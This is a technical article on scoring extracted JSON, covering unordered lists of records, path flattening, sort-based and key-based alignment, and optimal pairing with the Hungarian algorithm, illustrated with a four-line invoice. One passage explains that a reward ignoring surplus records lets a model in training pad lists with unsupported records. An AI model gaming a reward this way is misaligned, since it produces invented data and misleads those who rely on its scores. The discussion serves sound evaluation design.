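# Matching unordered lists and nested records when scoring extracted JSON

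## Why two lists of records cannot be compared position by position

JSON extraction is the task of reading a document, such as an invoice, a contract or a news report, and writing chosen facts from it in JSON, a plain-text format for structured data. The user supplies a schema, which lists the fields to fill in and the type of value for each. A language model takes the document and the schema and returns a prediction, which is JSON containing the values it found. A scoring program then compares the prediction with the reference, the correct JSON for the same document (often called gold or ground truth), and computes a score.

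A single value, such as an invoice number, is easy to score because the prediction either matches the reference or doesn't. Lists of records are harder because the program must decide which predicted record goes with which reference record before it can compare their fields. An invoice can have any number of lines, and the model may return too many or too few. Pairing lines by position, first with first and second with second, fails on ordinary mistakes and sometimes even when the output has no mistakes.

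### What order means in JSON

*The JavaScript Object Notation (JSON) Data Interchange Format* (Bray, 2017), the internet standard for JSON, defines an object as an unordered collection of name/value pairs and an array as an ordered sequence of values. An object that gives a quantity and then an amount is therefore the same as one that gives the amount first, while the arrays [1, 2] and [2, 1] differ. *JSON Schema* (Dusseault, Wright and Andrews, 2026), a draft standard for the usual schema language, makes the same distinction when it defines equality, and counts two arrays as equal only if the values at each position are equal.

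JSON has no separate notation for an unordered collection of records, though, so people normally store several records in an array, which has an order whether or not the order means anything. TC39's *The JSON Data Interchange Syntax*, a second standard for the format from the committee behind JavaScript, does not define a meaning for the order of values in an array. The data's producers and consumers have to agree on one.

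Two examples in OpenAI's developer guide *Structured outputs* show that a schema may not indicate whether a list's order matters. The first turns a sentence about Alice and Bob going to a science fair into an event with a list of participants, and listing Bob before Alice would change nothing. The second extracts a research paper's authors, and in many disciplines the first author gets most of the credit. Both schemas describe the list as an array of strings.

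In many lists extracted from documents, as in the Alice-and-Bob example, order does not matter. *ExtractBench* (Ferguson, Pennington and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark from the company Contextual AI, describes the covenants of a credit agreement (the promises a borrower makes to a lender) as an array of objects whose order is irrelevant. The order of invoice lines usually does not matter either. Such arrays are better modeled as multisets, which are collections that ignore order but count duplicates. An ordinary set cannot contain the same element twice, whereas an invoice can list the same purchase on two lines.

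### An invoice with four lines

Take an invoice whose reference JSON looks like this:

```
{"items": [
  {"description": "Bolt",   "quantity": 10, "amount": 4.00},
  {"description": "Washer", "quantity": 20, "amount": 3.00},
  {"description": "Hinge",  "quantity": 2,  "amount": 9.00},
  {"description": "Paint",  "quantity": 1,  "amount": 15.00}
]}
```

Each object inside the list is a record. The four records are R1 (Bolt, 10, 4.00), R2 (Washer, 20, 3.00), R3 (Hinge, 2, 9.00) and R4 (Paint, 1, 15.00), where the last value is the amount charged for the whole line. A leaf is a string, number, boolean or null at the bottom of the structure. Four records with three fields each make 12 leaves. Each leaf's location is given by its path. JSON tools usually count list positions from zero, so items[2].amount is the path to 9.00, the amount for the hinges.

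Now suppose that a model reads the same invoice and returns one of seven altered versions.

| | What changes | Records in the prediction | Number of records | Values filled in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (a) | R1 and R2 exchange places | R2, R1, R3, R4 | 4 | 12 |
| (b) | R1 is omitted | R2, R3, R4 | 3 | 9 |
| (c) | R1 appears twice in a row | R1, R1, R2, R3, R4 | 5 | 15 |
| (d) | R3 and R4 exchange amounts | R1, R2, (Hinge, 2, 15.00), (Paint, 1, 9.00) | 4 | 12 |
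| (e) | R4 is split in two | R1, R2, R3, (Paint, –, –), (–, 1, 15.00) | 5 | 12 |
| (f) | R3 and R4 are merged | R1, R2, (Hinge, 2, 15.00) | 3 | 9 |
| (g) | Four invented records follow the real ones | R1, R2, R3, R4, X1, X2, X3, X4 | 8 | 24 |

A dash marks a field without a value. The model may write null there or leave the field out. A null is a leaf, so prediction (e) has 15 leaves if the nulls are written out. In the invented records X1 to X4, all three fields have values that occur nowhere in the reference.

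In (b), R1 is a missing record, one with no partner in the prediction. The second bolt line in (c) and the four invented records in (g) are surplus records, which have no partner in the reference. Prediction (e) contains a split entry (one reference record returned as two), and (f) contains a merged entry (two reference records returned as one). The record (Hinge, 2, 15.00) appears in both (d) and (f). In both cases the hinge has the paint's price, and only by checking the rest of the list can a reader tell whether the paint has the wrong amount or is absent from the prediction.

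Most of these errors turn up on real documents. In *ExtractBench*, an unrelated benchmark of the same name from the company LlamaIndex, Zhang, Lyjak and colleagues (2026) report that the typical failures on long lists are truncation, duplicated or merged rows, hallucinated records, and values attached to the wrong record. These cover every item in the table except the order of the records, which they disregard, and the split entry. Their documents do include tables in which one record runs over several rows, which makes it easy to split a record by mistake.

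### Where position goes wrong

Prediction (a) contains all four records, and all are correct. The reference lists them from top to bottom, but the model swapped the bolts and the washers. A strict comparison by position therefore compares bolts with washers and marks two of the four records wrong, although the swap isn't an error if the order of the lines has no meaning.

Omitting a record does more damage. Without R1, the washers move up to first place and are compared with the bolts, the hinges with the washers, and the paint with the hinges, while the fourth place is empty. A single mistake by the model makes the comparison wrong at every position. In (c), the first bolt line is compared with its counterpart, but everything after it is one place too late.

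The harm done by a missing record depends on its position in the list. If a model stops early, the records it has already extracted keep their positions, but if it skips a record near the top, every later record shifts. The longest list that Zhang and colleagues use, a register of unclaimed property, has 26,725 rows. If a model skips the second row, the 26,723 rows after it each move up one position. Ferguson and colleagues reject matching by position because it fails when items are reordered, omitted or spurious.

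Sorting both lists before comparing them fixes (a) but not (b) or (c), where the lists still differ in length and every record after the gap or the copy is still shifted. Sorting also makes the comparison depend on the field used for sorting. In alphabetical order, the reference list is Bolt, Hinge, Paint, Washer. If the model misreads one letter and returns "Volt" instead of "Bolt", its sorted list is Hinge, Paint, Volt, Washer, and three of the four records are compared with the wrong record.

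Comparing all the values on each side as one unordered collection would miss values placed in the wrong record. Prediction (d) contains exactly the 12 values of the reference, so the two collections are identical, but it wrongly lists the paint at 9.00 and the hinges at 15.00. A usable comparison has to let records change position in the list while keeping the values inside each record together.

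### Why a valid prediction can still be wrong

A validator, a program that checks JSON against a schema, catches none of the seven changes under an ordinary invoice schema. Such a schema might require a list of objects, each with a description that is a string or null, and a quantity and an amount that are numbers or null. An empty list would fit this schema, and so would all seven predictions, provided the model writes nulls for the dashes in (e).

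This limit comes more from the rules of validation than from careless schema-writing. Under the rules set by Dusseault and colleagues, a validation keyword may accept or reject JSON input based only on the schema and that input. The validator therefore doesn't use the invoice or the reference, so it cannot check the output against the invoice's four lines or its price of 9.00 for hinges.

A stricter schema helps only a little, because rules that catch these errors can also reject correct records. Forbidding null would reject (e), but also a faithful reading of any invoice that leaves a quantity blank. The *array* page of the JSON Schema reference manual describes a setting, uniqueItems, that requires every item in a list to be different. It would reject the duplicate in (c), but also a correct record of two identical purchases. The same page describes limits on the length of a list, but one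 schema normally serves every invoice, so a minimum of four lines would reject every invoice that has three.

Some systems go further and force the model's output to fit the schema as it is generated. OpenAI's version supports only minimum and maximum length constraints on arrays, and OpenAI warns developers that the output can still contain mistakes. Ferguson and colleagues tested six models on tables of sports results. The models produced valid JSON in 27 of 30 attempts, but only 12.5% of the fields passed. They attribute the gap to how their scorer treats arrays, since it penalises structural discrepancies in deeply nested athlete records even where the individual values are largely right. The 12.5% therefore reflects how the lists were scored as well as how well the models read the tables.

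Arithmetic can catch a few errors that a schema cannot. The four amounts add up to 31.00. If the invoice prints that total, then (b), (c) and (f) must be wrong, because their amounts add up to 27.00, 35.00 and 22.00. The exchanged amounts in (d) still add up to 31.00, so finding that error requires comparing the prediction with the reference record by record.

### Two decisions behind every score

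Anyone who writes a scorer for lists has to decide which items to compare and how to add up the comparisons. Chen, Gantt and colleagues (2023), in *A Unified View of Evaluation Metrics for Structured Prediction*, found this pattern in metrics for a wide range of language tasks, from extracting events to parsing sentences. Each metric matches parts of the prediction with parts of the reference and sums the similarity of the matched pairs. Most then normalise the sum, dividing it by some measure of size so that the result lies between 0 and 1.

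The usual ways of normalising are precision, recall and F1. In the simplest case a predicted record counts as matched only if it equals its partner exactly:

- precision = matched records / predicted records
- recall = matched records / reference records
- F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Precision is the share of returned records that are correct, and recall is the share of expected records that the model returned. Suppose an invoice has ten lines and a model returns eight records, six of them correct. Precision is 6/8, or 0.75, recall is 6/10, or 0.60, and F1 is about 0.67. F1 can also be calculated directly as twice the number of correct records divided by the sum of the two list lengths, here 12/18.

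F1 stays close to the lower of precision and recall. A model that returns only one record from that invoice, and gets it right, has a precision of 1 and a recall of 0.1. Their average is 0.55, but F1 is only 0.18.

Reporting precision and recall separately also helps distinguish omitted data from invented data. Zhang and colleagues, who count matched values rather than whole records, found that the model Gemini 3.5 Flash averaged 83.7% precision and 26.5% recall on documents of more than 50 pages. It missed most of the values it should have returned, though those it did return were mostly correct. Where recall was higher than precision, the gap was much smaller. The extraction service Extend, for instance, had 77.4% precision and 80.9% recall on documents of 11 to 50 pages, which suggests duplicated or invented records.

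Deciding whether two records match requires a choice about partial credit. The records (Bolt, 10, 4.00) and (Bolt, 12, 4.00) differ in one of three fields. Chen and colleagues describe a product similarity, which multiplies the field scores, so with exact comparison one wrong field reduces the record's score to 0. A scorer that averages the fields gives the same pair 2/3. Partial credit also makes it harder to decide which records to pair. Under all-or-nothing equality, only identical records can match. With partial credit, one predicted record may resemble several reference records to different degrees, and the total score depends on which records are paired.

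The second decision, what to divide by, matters just as much even when the pairs stay the same. Dividing by the length of the reference list alone gives recall, which does not penalize extra records, while dividing by the length of the predicted list alone gives precision, which does not penalize missing ones.

A lenient denominator is a minor flaw when comparing two finished systems, but a bigger problem when developers train a model on the score. In reinforcement learning, the model being trained is called the policy, and training pushes it to increase a number called the reward. If the reward is the score of the policy's JSON and surplus records are not penalized, the policy can add records to a list without evidence that they belong there. This padding can never lower the reward, and a lucky guess raises it.

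## Flattening JSON into paths and comparing leaf by leaf

The simplest way to score JSON is to flatten it into a list of leaves, each with its path, and check them one at a time. The path of a leaf inside a list includes the record's position, so this method pairs records by position even if nobody meant it to.

### From nested JSON to a list of leaves

A flattening program starts at the outermost object with an empty path. When it enters a field it adds the field's name to the path, and when it enters a list it adds the item's index. On reaching a leaf, it writes down the path and the value. The first two lines of the invoice become:

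```
items[0].description = "Bolt"
items[0].quantity    = 10
items[0].amount      = 4.00
items[1].description = "Washer"
items[1].quantity    = 20
items[1].amount      = 3.00
```

The program flattens the prediction in the same way, then looks up each reference path there and compares the two values. Agenta's *Classification and Entity Extraction Evaluators*, the documentation for a testing platform, describes one tool that does this. The tool gives two items in a hobbies list the paths hobbies.0 and hobbies.1, awards 1 for each matching path-value pair, and averages the results.

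Paths have to match exactly, including the field names, which is rarely a problem when the schema fixes those names. But *AgenticIE* (Colakoglu, Solmaz and Fürst, 2025) deals with declarations about construction products, parts of which follow no fixed schema. Its scorer gives 0 for every reference key missing from the prediction, so a correct value under a differently worded key gets no credit.

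### What one shifted record does to the score

Singh, Khurdula and colleagues (2026), in *The Structured Output Benchmark*, use flattening to compare 21 language models. Let G be the set of leaf paths in the reference and P the set in the prediction. Two of their seven metrics are:

- value accuracy = (paths in G at which the prediction has exactly the reference value) / |G|
- path F1 = 2 × |G ∩ P| / (|G| + |P|)

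Path F1, also called structure coverage, ignores the values and only tests whether the prediction has the right leaves in the right places. *Structure-BiEval* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) tests structure and values together. It stores each leaf as a triple of path, field name and value, and divides the number of triples that the prediction and the reference share by the number that occur in either (the Jaccard similarity). For tables, the paths include the row and column positions.

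Applied to the first four predictions from the invoice, the formulas give:

| | Value accuracy | Path F1 | Jaccard similarity of triples |
|---|---|---|---|
| (a) R1 and R2 exchange places | 6/12 = 0.50 | 1.00 | 6/18 = 0.33 |
| (b) R1 is omitted | 0/12 = 0 | 18/21 = 0.86 | 0/21 = 0 |
| (c) R1 appears twice | 3/12 = 0.25 | 24/27 = 0.89 | 3/24 = 0.13 |
| (d) R3 and R4 exchange amounts | 10/12 = 0.83 | 1.00 | 10/14 = 0.71 |

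Value accuracy ranks these predictions almost backwards. Prediction (d) scores highest despite having the wrong price for two products. Prediction (a) scores 0.50, although it has no errors if order is irrelevant. Prediction (b) contains three perfect records and scores 0.

If a list has n records that differ in every field, and the model skips the k-th, value accuracy is (k − 1)/n. Accuracy is 0 if the model skips the bolts, which come first, and 3/4 if it skips the paint, which comes last. Real lists often repeat values, so the drop is usually a little smaller. If every line had a quantity of 1, for example, the quantities would still match by coincidence after a shift. A blank record in place of the bolts would keep the other three lines aligned and raise (b) from 0 to 9/12, although it adds no information.

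Singh and colleagues also multiply value accuracy by a gate based on path F1. On text documents, the score falls to 0 if path F1 is below 0.95, so (c) would drop from 0.25 to 0. A prediction with the first three lines correct but the paint missing would also score 0, since its path F1 is 0.86. For images and audio, the gate is softer, min(1, (path F1 / 0.90)²), and that prediction would score 0.68 instead of 0.75.

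The best value accuracy in the benchmark was 83.0% on text (GLM-4.7), 67.2% on images (Gemma 4 31B) and 23.7% on audio (Gemini 2.5 Flash). The models received the images and recordings as text transcripts. They handled structure much better than values. On the text documents, GPT-5.4's output fitted the schema 99.9% of the time and contained 99.6% of the reference paths (path recall), but its value accuracy was 82.5%.

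Some of the audio result may come from the scoring. Schemas that the benchmark classes as hard, which contain lists of objects or at least three levels of nesting, make up 98% of the audio tasks but 61% of the text tasks, so lists probably have more chances to shift in the audio tasks. The audio inputs are also much longer, averaging about 7,400 tokens against 900 for text, and Singh and colleagues do not report a score with matched records that would separate the two effects. Gemini 2.5 Flash reaches 46.4% on their more lenient metric, which gives partial credit for shared words, but this metric also looks values up by path and so doesn't correct for a shift.

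### When position is the right test

Singh and colleagues keep the indices on purpose because, they argue, putting items in the correct position is part of the task for ordered sequences such as receipt lines, speaker turns and timeline events. They acknowledge that their method treats every list as ordered, which can over-penalise lists whose order has no meaning.

They show that order can matter, but comparing positions is stricter than comparing order. If the extraction misses one speaker turn, every later turn has the wrong index but is still in the right order. A scorer that aligns the two sequences and allows gaps would penalize only the missing turn.

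Comparing list items by index is right when their positions have meaning. *Object Aligner* (Drchal, 2026), which presents a scoring library for JSON, gives the example of a list of two years that mark the start and end of a period. Swapping the years changes the meaning, and a schema can require exactly two values. The same is true of coordinates.

Comparing by position is also fair when the model has been told where each value goes. Zhao and colleagues convert a table into sentences that give the row number, column and value of each cell, and ask a model to rebuild the table, so a model that moves a row has failed to follow its input. They justify comparing by position on the grounds that web services expect data in fixed positions. That is true of programs that read a list by index, but not of a program that adds up the invoice lines.

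### Nested lists, empty lists and nulls

If each invoice line had its own list of delivery dates, the second date for the hinges would be at items[2].deliveries[1]. That path contains two positions, and an error in either one makes the leaf wrong. Omitting the bolts would also shift every delivery date on the later lines, so a record with a long inner list loses more points than one with a short list. Zhang and colleagues' ExtractBench avoids part of this problem by treating a list of simple values inside a record as a single value. The order within the list still matters, and one wrong date makes the whole list wrong.

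An empty list has no leaves, so basic flattening drops it, and an object with an empty `items` list produces the same result as one with no `items` field. If the reference list is empty and the model invents four lines, path F1 falls, but value accuracy doesn't change because it checks only reference paths. A program can preserve the difference between an empty list and a missing field by recording the empty list as a value at the path `items`.

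Nulls cause a similar problem because a model can either write null or omit the field. Prediction (e), which splits the paint line in two, has a value accuracy of 10/12 either way. Its path F1 is 0.89 if the model writes the nulls but 0.83 if it omits those fields, even though the extracted information is identical. Zhang and colleagues remove this difference by scoring an omitted field as null.

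### Dropping the index

The most direct fix is to delete the list positions from the paths, so items[2].amount becomes items.amount. Each side is then a multiset of field-value pairs. The usual score is entity-level F1, which counts matching pairs instead of matching records.

This fixes the shifts. Prediction (a) now scores 1, (b) scores 18/21, or 0.86, and (c) scores 24/27, or 0.89. But (d) also scores 1, because the bag no longer shows which amount belongs to the hinges.

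*KIEval* (Khang, Jung et al., 2025) demonstrates the problem with a three-item receipt. A constructed prediction contains every name, count and price on the receipt but combines them wrongly, and its entity-level F1 is still 1. When the scorer pairs predicted items with reference items and counts only values inside the right item, F1 falls to 1/3, and no complete item is correct. The document-reading model Donut made the same kind of error in practice when it attached the prices on one receipt to the wrong items, possibly because the photograph was tilted. Entity-level F1 for the price field was still 1, while the score after pairing was 0.

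A bag of pairs can still be useful as a second score, because it separates reading errors from placement errors. *LitXBench* (2026), a benchmark for extracting experiments from scientific papers, scores measurements regardless of which material they belong to and scores the materials separately. *HySem* (PP and Iyer, 2024) ignores field names too. It measures the share of table cells whose text appears anywhere in the JSON, and tests the structure separately with questions about individual leaves.

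### How far the scores differ on real output

Two studies score the same outputs with and without regard to where the values are. Neither compares scoring by list position with scoring by matched records, so they don't measure how much the index alone lowers the score, but they do show how much misplacement can go undetected when values are compared as a bag.

Khang and colleagues tested six models on CORD, a collection of receipts:

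| Model | Entity-level F1 | F1 after pairing items |
|---|---|---|
| LayoutXLM | 95.43 | 92.88 |
| LayoutLMv3 | 95.13 | 91.84 |
| Donut | 84.93 | 84.47 |
| GPT-4o | 73.56 | 72.93 |
| Qwen2-VL | 77.07 | 77.07 |
| InternVL 2.5 | 54.99 | 54.54 |

The differences are small. The largest two are for LayoutXLM and LayoutLMv3, which only label words, so the researchers assembled the items afterwards with a simple rule that fills one slot after another. That rule may have caused some of the errors. The four models that wrote structured output directly lost at most 0.63 points. Scores fell much further when whole items had to be correct, to 82.68 for LayoutXLM and 68.26 for Donut.

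The gap can be far larger in deeply nested data. In *Right Values, Wrong Places*, Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2026) gave models a shuffled list of 48 complete records and asked them to arrange the records in a hierarchy, using identifiers supplied with each one. The task involved no reading or guessing. In a five-level hierarchy, Gemma 4 12B preserved 97.2% of the values but put only 53.4% at the correct path. In a two-level hierarchy, it preserved 100% and put 99.7% at the correct path.

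Gemma tended to close a container too early and write later groups at a shallower level, which put 497 records outside the intended hierarchy and only 8 in another record's place. An exact path comparison counts every leaf in these shallower groups as wrong, even when each record's values are still together.

### Sorting both lists first

Sorting keeps the indices but puts both lists in the same order before flattening. It raises (a) to 12/12 but leaves (b) and (c) at 0/12 and 3/12 when the lists are sorted by description.

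Sorting can also give a good prediction a low score. If the only mistake is "Volt" for "Bolt", sorting by description cuts value accuracy from 11/12 to 3/12. A misread value misaligns the records only if it changes a record's position in the sorted list. In a list sorted by amount, misreading the paint's price as 16.00 instead of 15.00 would leave the paint last, but misreading it as 1.50 would move the paint to the front and shift all the other records.

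The choice of sort field affects the score even when the model has read every value correctly but put some in the wrong record. Sorted by description, (d) scores 10/12. Sorted by amount, it scores 8/12, because the program compares the hinges with the paint and only their amounts agree. Sorting is therefore safest on a field the model almost never gets wrong, and only when the two lists have the same length.

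### Replacing the index with an identity key

A better repair is to replace the index with a value that identifies the record, such as an invoice line number or an insurance claim number. If descriptions are unique, the path items[2].amount can become items[Hinge].amount. Prediction (a) then scores 12/12, (b) scores 9/12 and (d) scores 10/12, as a reader would expect. Misreading the bolt line's description as "Volt" loses the points for all three of its leaves, even though the quantity and amount are correct. The other lines are unaffected, so the score is 9/12.

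Repeated keys need special handling. In (c), both bolt lines produce the same three paths. A program that stores them in an ordinary map overwrites the first copy with the second, so the duplicate disappears and the prediction scores 12/12. The program also loses real data when an invoice lists two separate purchases of bolts. Zhang, Wu and colleagues keep every copy when a key occurs twice in the model's output, but count at most one as correct, so the rest lower precision.

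Many identifiers are unique only within their parent. If every order numbers its shipments from 1, the key must also include the order. Repeated identifiers also lead models to misplace records. When Zhang, Wu and colleagues made every identifier in the five-level task unique, the number of records that Qwen3.5-9B wrote in another valid location fell from 111 to 8. But few more outputs became completely correct, because the models still omitted records.

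Often the document contains no usable key. *Beyond Tables* (Liang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a database built from a financial report, where the system generates company identifiers that never appear in the text. An invoice without printed line numbers has a similar problem. If the model numbers the lines itself and skips one, it will probably number the rest consecutively, so the line number again records only a line's position in the extracted list.

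Generated identifiers can differ from those in the reference even when the content is the same. Drchal describes a staff list in which the prediction gives every person a new number and uses the new numbers consistently to show who mentors whom. Matching people by number would pair none of them, so Drchal's library works out which predicted number corresponds to which reference number before it scores the links.

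A model can also choose the wrong field as the key. In a test on protein data, Zhang, Wu and colleagues asked for atoms keyed by name, but Ministral 3 8B often keyed them by serial number. It preserved nearly all the values but put 1,992 records outside the expected hierarchy.

All these failures come from relying on one field to identify a record. In ExtractBench, Zhang and colleagues instead pair records one-to-one so that the fewest fields mismatch, without using identity keys. The line that begins with "Volt" is still paired with the bolts under that rule, because its quantity and amount agree.

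## Pairing records by optimal assignment

A program can pair records without a key by comparing every reference record with every predicted record and choosing the one-to-one pairing with the highest total similarity. Mathematicians call this the assignment problem and usually illustrate it with a manager who must give each worker one job.

### From two lists to a matrix

The program first builds a matrix with one row per reference record and one column per predicted record. Each cell holds the similarity of two records, for example the share of their fields that have equal values. Prediction (b), which omits the bolts, gives this matrix:

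| | Washer | Hinge | Paint | (no record) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1 Bolt | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| R2 Washer | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| R3 Hinge | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| R4 Paint | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

The last column is filler that makes the matrix square. A reference record paired with it counts as missing. If the prediction is the longer list, the program adds filler rows instead, and the surplus predicted records are paired with those. The filler cells can hold any value, as long as they all hold the same one, because every complete pairing uses the same number of them.

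The program then picks one cell in each row and each column so that the sum is as large as possible. For the seven predictions from the invoice, the result is:

| | Imperfect pairs | Missing | Surplus | Total similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (a) R1 and R2 exchange places | none | none | none | 4.00 |
| (b) R1 is omitted | none | R1 | none | 3.00 |
| (c) R1 appears twice | none | none | one bolt line | 4.00 |
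| (d) R3 and R4 exchange amounts | R3 and R4, 2/3 each | none | none | 3.33 |
| (e) R4 is split in two | R4 with (–, 1, 15.00), 2/3 | none | (Paint, –, –) | 3.67 |
| (f) R3 and R4 are merged | R3 with (Hinge, 2, 15.00), 2/3 | R4 | none | 2.67 |
| (g) Four invented records | none | none | X1 to X4 | 4.00 |

Prediction (b), which had a value accuracy of 0 when compared by path, now has three perfect pairs and one missing record. The exchanged amounts in (d), which a bag of field-value pairs could not detect, now lower the scores of two records by a third of a point each. But (a), (c) and (g) have the same total, because surplus records don't change it. Whether they lower the final score depends on what the scorer divides by.

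The method also pairs records that have nothing in common. If a model omits the bolts and invents a line for nails, both lists have four records, and the program pairs the bolts with the nails at a similarity of 0. Some scorers therefore reject pairs below a minimum similarity.

### Why greedy pairing can lose

A simpler program would take the most similar pair in the matrix, set both records aside, and repeat. This greedy method fails on a matrix as small as this one:

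| | P1 | P2 |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 0.8 |
| B | 0.8 | 0.1 |

The greedy program pairs A with P1 for 0.9, which leaves B with P2 for 0.1, a total of 1.0. Pairing A with P2 and B with P1 gives 1.6. A matches both P1 and P2 well, but B matches only P1 well, so the program should pair A with P2, its second-best match.

Such conflicts arise when several records look alike. *Extended Overview of DocILE 2023* (Šimsa, Uřičář and colleagues, 2023) describes a competition in reading business documents, where one task was to find the line items and group their fields correctly. The paper illustrates the scoring with three reference items and three predicted ones, where the two fields of one reference item appear in two of the predicted items. A greedy program may pair that reference item with the wrong one of the two and match three fields in total, while the best pairing matches four.

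*STAR-OPD* (Sun, Ma and Yu, 2026) provides some evidence that the choice between optimal and greedy pairing matters in training. The study trained a small model to extract opinions from product reviews, using a reward that depends on how predicted opinions are paired with reference opinions. Replacing optimal pairing with greedy pairing lowered the trained model's F1 from 0.747 to 0.735. This does not show how much greedy pairing distorts the score of a finished model. On short lists, though, optimal pairing takes so little compute that there is little reason to use greedy pairing instead.

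### How the Hungarian algorithm works

Trying every pairing is practical only for very short lists. Two lists of four records can be paired in 24 ways, but two lists of 20 can be paired in about 2.4 quintillion. The Hungarian algorithm, which Harold Kuhn published in 1955, finds the best pairing without trying them all. In modern versions, the running time grows with the cube of the list length, so doubling the length makes the algorithm take about eight times as long.

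The example below adds a third record to the matrix above:

| | P1 | P2 | P3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.3 |
| B | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| C | 0.2 | 0.7 | 0.7 |

The algorithm works with costs, so the first step is to replace each similarity by its distance from the largest value in its row:

| | P1 | P2 | P3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0.1 | 0.6 |
| B | 0 | 0.7 | 0.6 |
| C | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |

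The next step is to subtract the smallest cost in each column from the whole column, which changes nothing here because every column already contains a zero. Three zeros with no two in the same row or column would give the best pairing, but there is no such set because A and B both have their only zero under P1.

To create another zero, the algorithm covers all the existing ones with as few lines as possible. Two lines are enough, one through column P1 and one through row C. The smallest uncovered cost is 0.1. The algorithm subtracts 0.1 from every uncovered cell and adds it to the cell where the lines cross:

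| | P1 | P2 | P3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| B | 0 | 0.6 | 0.5 |
| C | 0.6 | 0 | 0 |

B must take P1, which leaves P2 for A and P3 for C. The similarities of these pairs are 0.8, 0.8 and 0.7, a total of 2.3. The greedy method would reach at most 1.8. In a larger matrix, the algorithm repeats the covering step until it can choose enough zeros.

These subtractions never change which pairing is best. A complete pairing uses exactly one cell from each row and column, so subtracting a number from a whole row or column lowers the cost of every pairing by the same amount. The covering step also preserves the best pairing, because it only subtracts 0.1 from each uncovered row and adds 0.1 to each covered column. Since no cost falls below zero, a pairing made up entirely of zeros has the lowest possible total cost.

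### When two pairings tie

The highest total is always a single number, but more than one pairing may reach it. Suppose an invoice has two bolt lines, and the model gets one right and misreads the other:

| | Predicted (Bolt, 10, 4) | Predicted (Bolt, 7, 4) |
|---|---|---|
| Reference (Bolt, 10, 4) | 3 fields agree | 2 fields agree |
| Reference (Bolt, 10, 6) | 2 fields agree | 1 field agrees |

Pairing the records in the order shown gives 3 + 1 = 4 matching fields, and pairing them crosswise gives 2 + 2 = 4, so a scorer that only adds up matching fields gives both pairings the same score. A scorer that counts exact records finds one in the first pairing and none in the second. A scorer that counts every pair agreeing on at least half of the fields finds one in the first pairing and two in the second.

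The implementation, and often the order of the records, determines which of the two tied assignments a program returns. Shuffling the predicted records can then change a score that is meant to ignore order. One remedy is to add a small bonus to each cell where the two records are identical. If the cells count matching fields and there are n pairs, a bonus smaller than 1/n breaks ties in favor of identical records but can never outweigh a difference of one field.

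### What to put in the matrix

The algorithm finds the best pairing for any matrix, so whether the pairs make sense depends on how similarity is measured. Researchers had tried several similarity measures before they applied the method to JSON. In coreference resolution, the task of grouping the phrases in a text that refer to the same person or thing, Xiaoqiang Luo's CEAF metric (2005) pairs reference groups with predicted groups by the phrases they share. DROP (2019), a reading test in which some questions have several answers, pairs reference answers with predicted answers by the words they share.

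*Evaluating Multi-Dimensional Generalization of Large Language Models in Temporal Extraction Tasks* (Iqbal, Dutt and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar method for lists of time expressions. It finds the longest sequence of words that appears in both expressions in the same order, and divides its length by that of the longer expression, so "Monday" and "early on Monday" have a similarity of 1/3.

The simplest measure of similarity between records with several fields is the number of fields that agree. *VAREX* (Barzelay, Azulai and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of 1,777 filled-in US government forms, uses this field overlap to pair the rows of tables. Its lists are short. The 332 documents that contain lists of records have a median of three rows, and 27% of them have lists with only one element. The choice of similarity measure therefore matters less there than it would on a long invoice.

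Field overlap weights every field equally, although some identify a record much better than others. If every line on an invoice has a quantity of 1, the shared quantity adds the same amount to every cell and doesn't affect the pairing. But if only half the lines have that quantity, it can cause a badly misread line to be paired with the wrong one.

Some scorers compare the sources of values rather than the values themselves. *NEXT-EVAL* (Kim, Kim and Jeong, 2025) tests whether models can find repeated records on web pages, such as the products in a shop. The model returns each record as a set of XPaths, which are addresses of pieces of text in the page's code. The similarity of two records is the number of XPaths they share divided by the number that occur in either. If the reference record has three XPaths, and the predicted record has two of these and one from the next product, the similarity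 is 2/4.

Location can distinguish records with identical values. Two identical purchases on a web page have different XPaths, so they don't tie. DocILE's scorer also relies on location. It counts a field as matched if it has the right type and its box covers exactly the same characters on the page as the reference box, and it pairs line items so that as many fields as possible match. The main ranking doesn't check the extracted text. Neither method works on ordinary JSON output, which contains values but not their positions in the document.

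### Near misses and noisy fields

Exact comparison treats a small misreading like a completely wrong value. *Building and Auditing Chemical Datasets with LLMs* (bin Javaid, Ben Hicham and colleagues, 2026) uses a graded measure to score experiments extracted from papers on plastic recycling. It gives each of ten fields a penalty between 0 and 1, averages the ten, and pairs the records so that the total penalty is as small as possible. It could not match records by a key because one paper often reports several runs with the same catalyst and solvent.

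For a number, the penalty is the relative error divided by 20%, capped at 1. If the bolts cost 4.00, an extracted amount of 4.40 gets a penalty of 0.5, and 5.00 gets the full penalty of 1. Catalyst names need only be 60% similar, since chemists write them in many ways, but the solvent must match exactly because it determines the type of reaction. A value that is null on only one side gets the full penalty.

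This tolerance has a drawback when the experiments in a paper resemble each other. If a model mixes values from two experiments, the program pairs the mixed record with whichever experiment it fits best, and the penalty may be small. If two of ten fields are completely wrong, the penalty is only 0.2, below the limit of 0.30 that bin Javaid and colleagues set for a correct record.

They also had a language model check each extracted record directly against the paper, and it caught errors among related experiments significantly better than the pairing method did. The language model agreed with human reviewers on 85.7% of the 112 records the reviewers checked. That sample deliberately included every record on which the two automatic methods disagreed, so it was probably harder than average.

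*HUGO-CS* (2026) is a dataset about cold spray, a method of coating surfaces with metal powder. It similarly uses the Hungarian algorithm to pair experiments that a language model extracted with those that people extracted from the same article.

An edit distance can account for the order of a sequence within a record. *LitXBench* compares the processing steps of two alloys by Levenshtein distance, the smallest number of insertions, deletions and replacements that turns one sequence into the other. Melting followed by casting is one insertion away from melting, casting and annealing. The alloys themselves can be listed in any order. Composition alone would be a poor basis for pairing them, because the benchmark's 101 materials have only 68 different compositions.

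*LitXBench* requires two measurements to be of the same kind, such as hardness, before it compares their values and units. It also compares the temperature and pressure of the test, which get twice the weight of a qualifier such as "at most".

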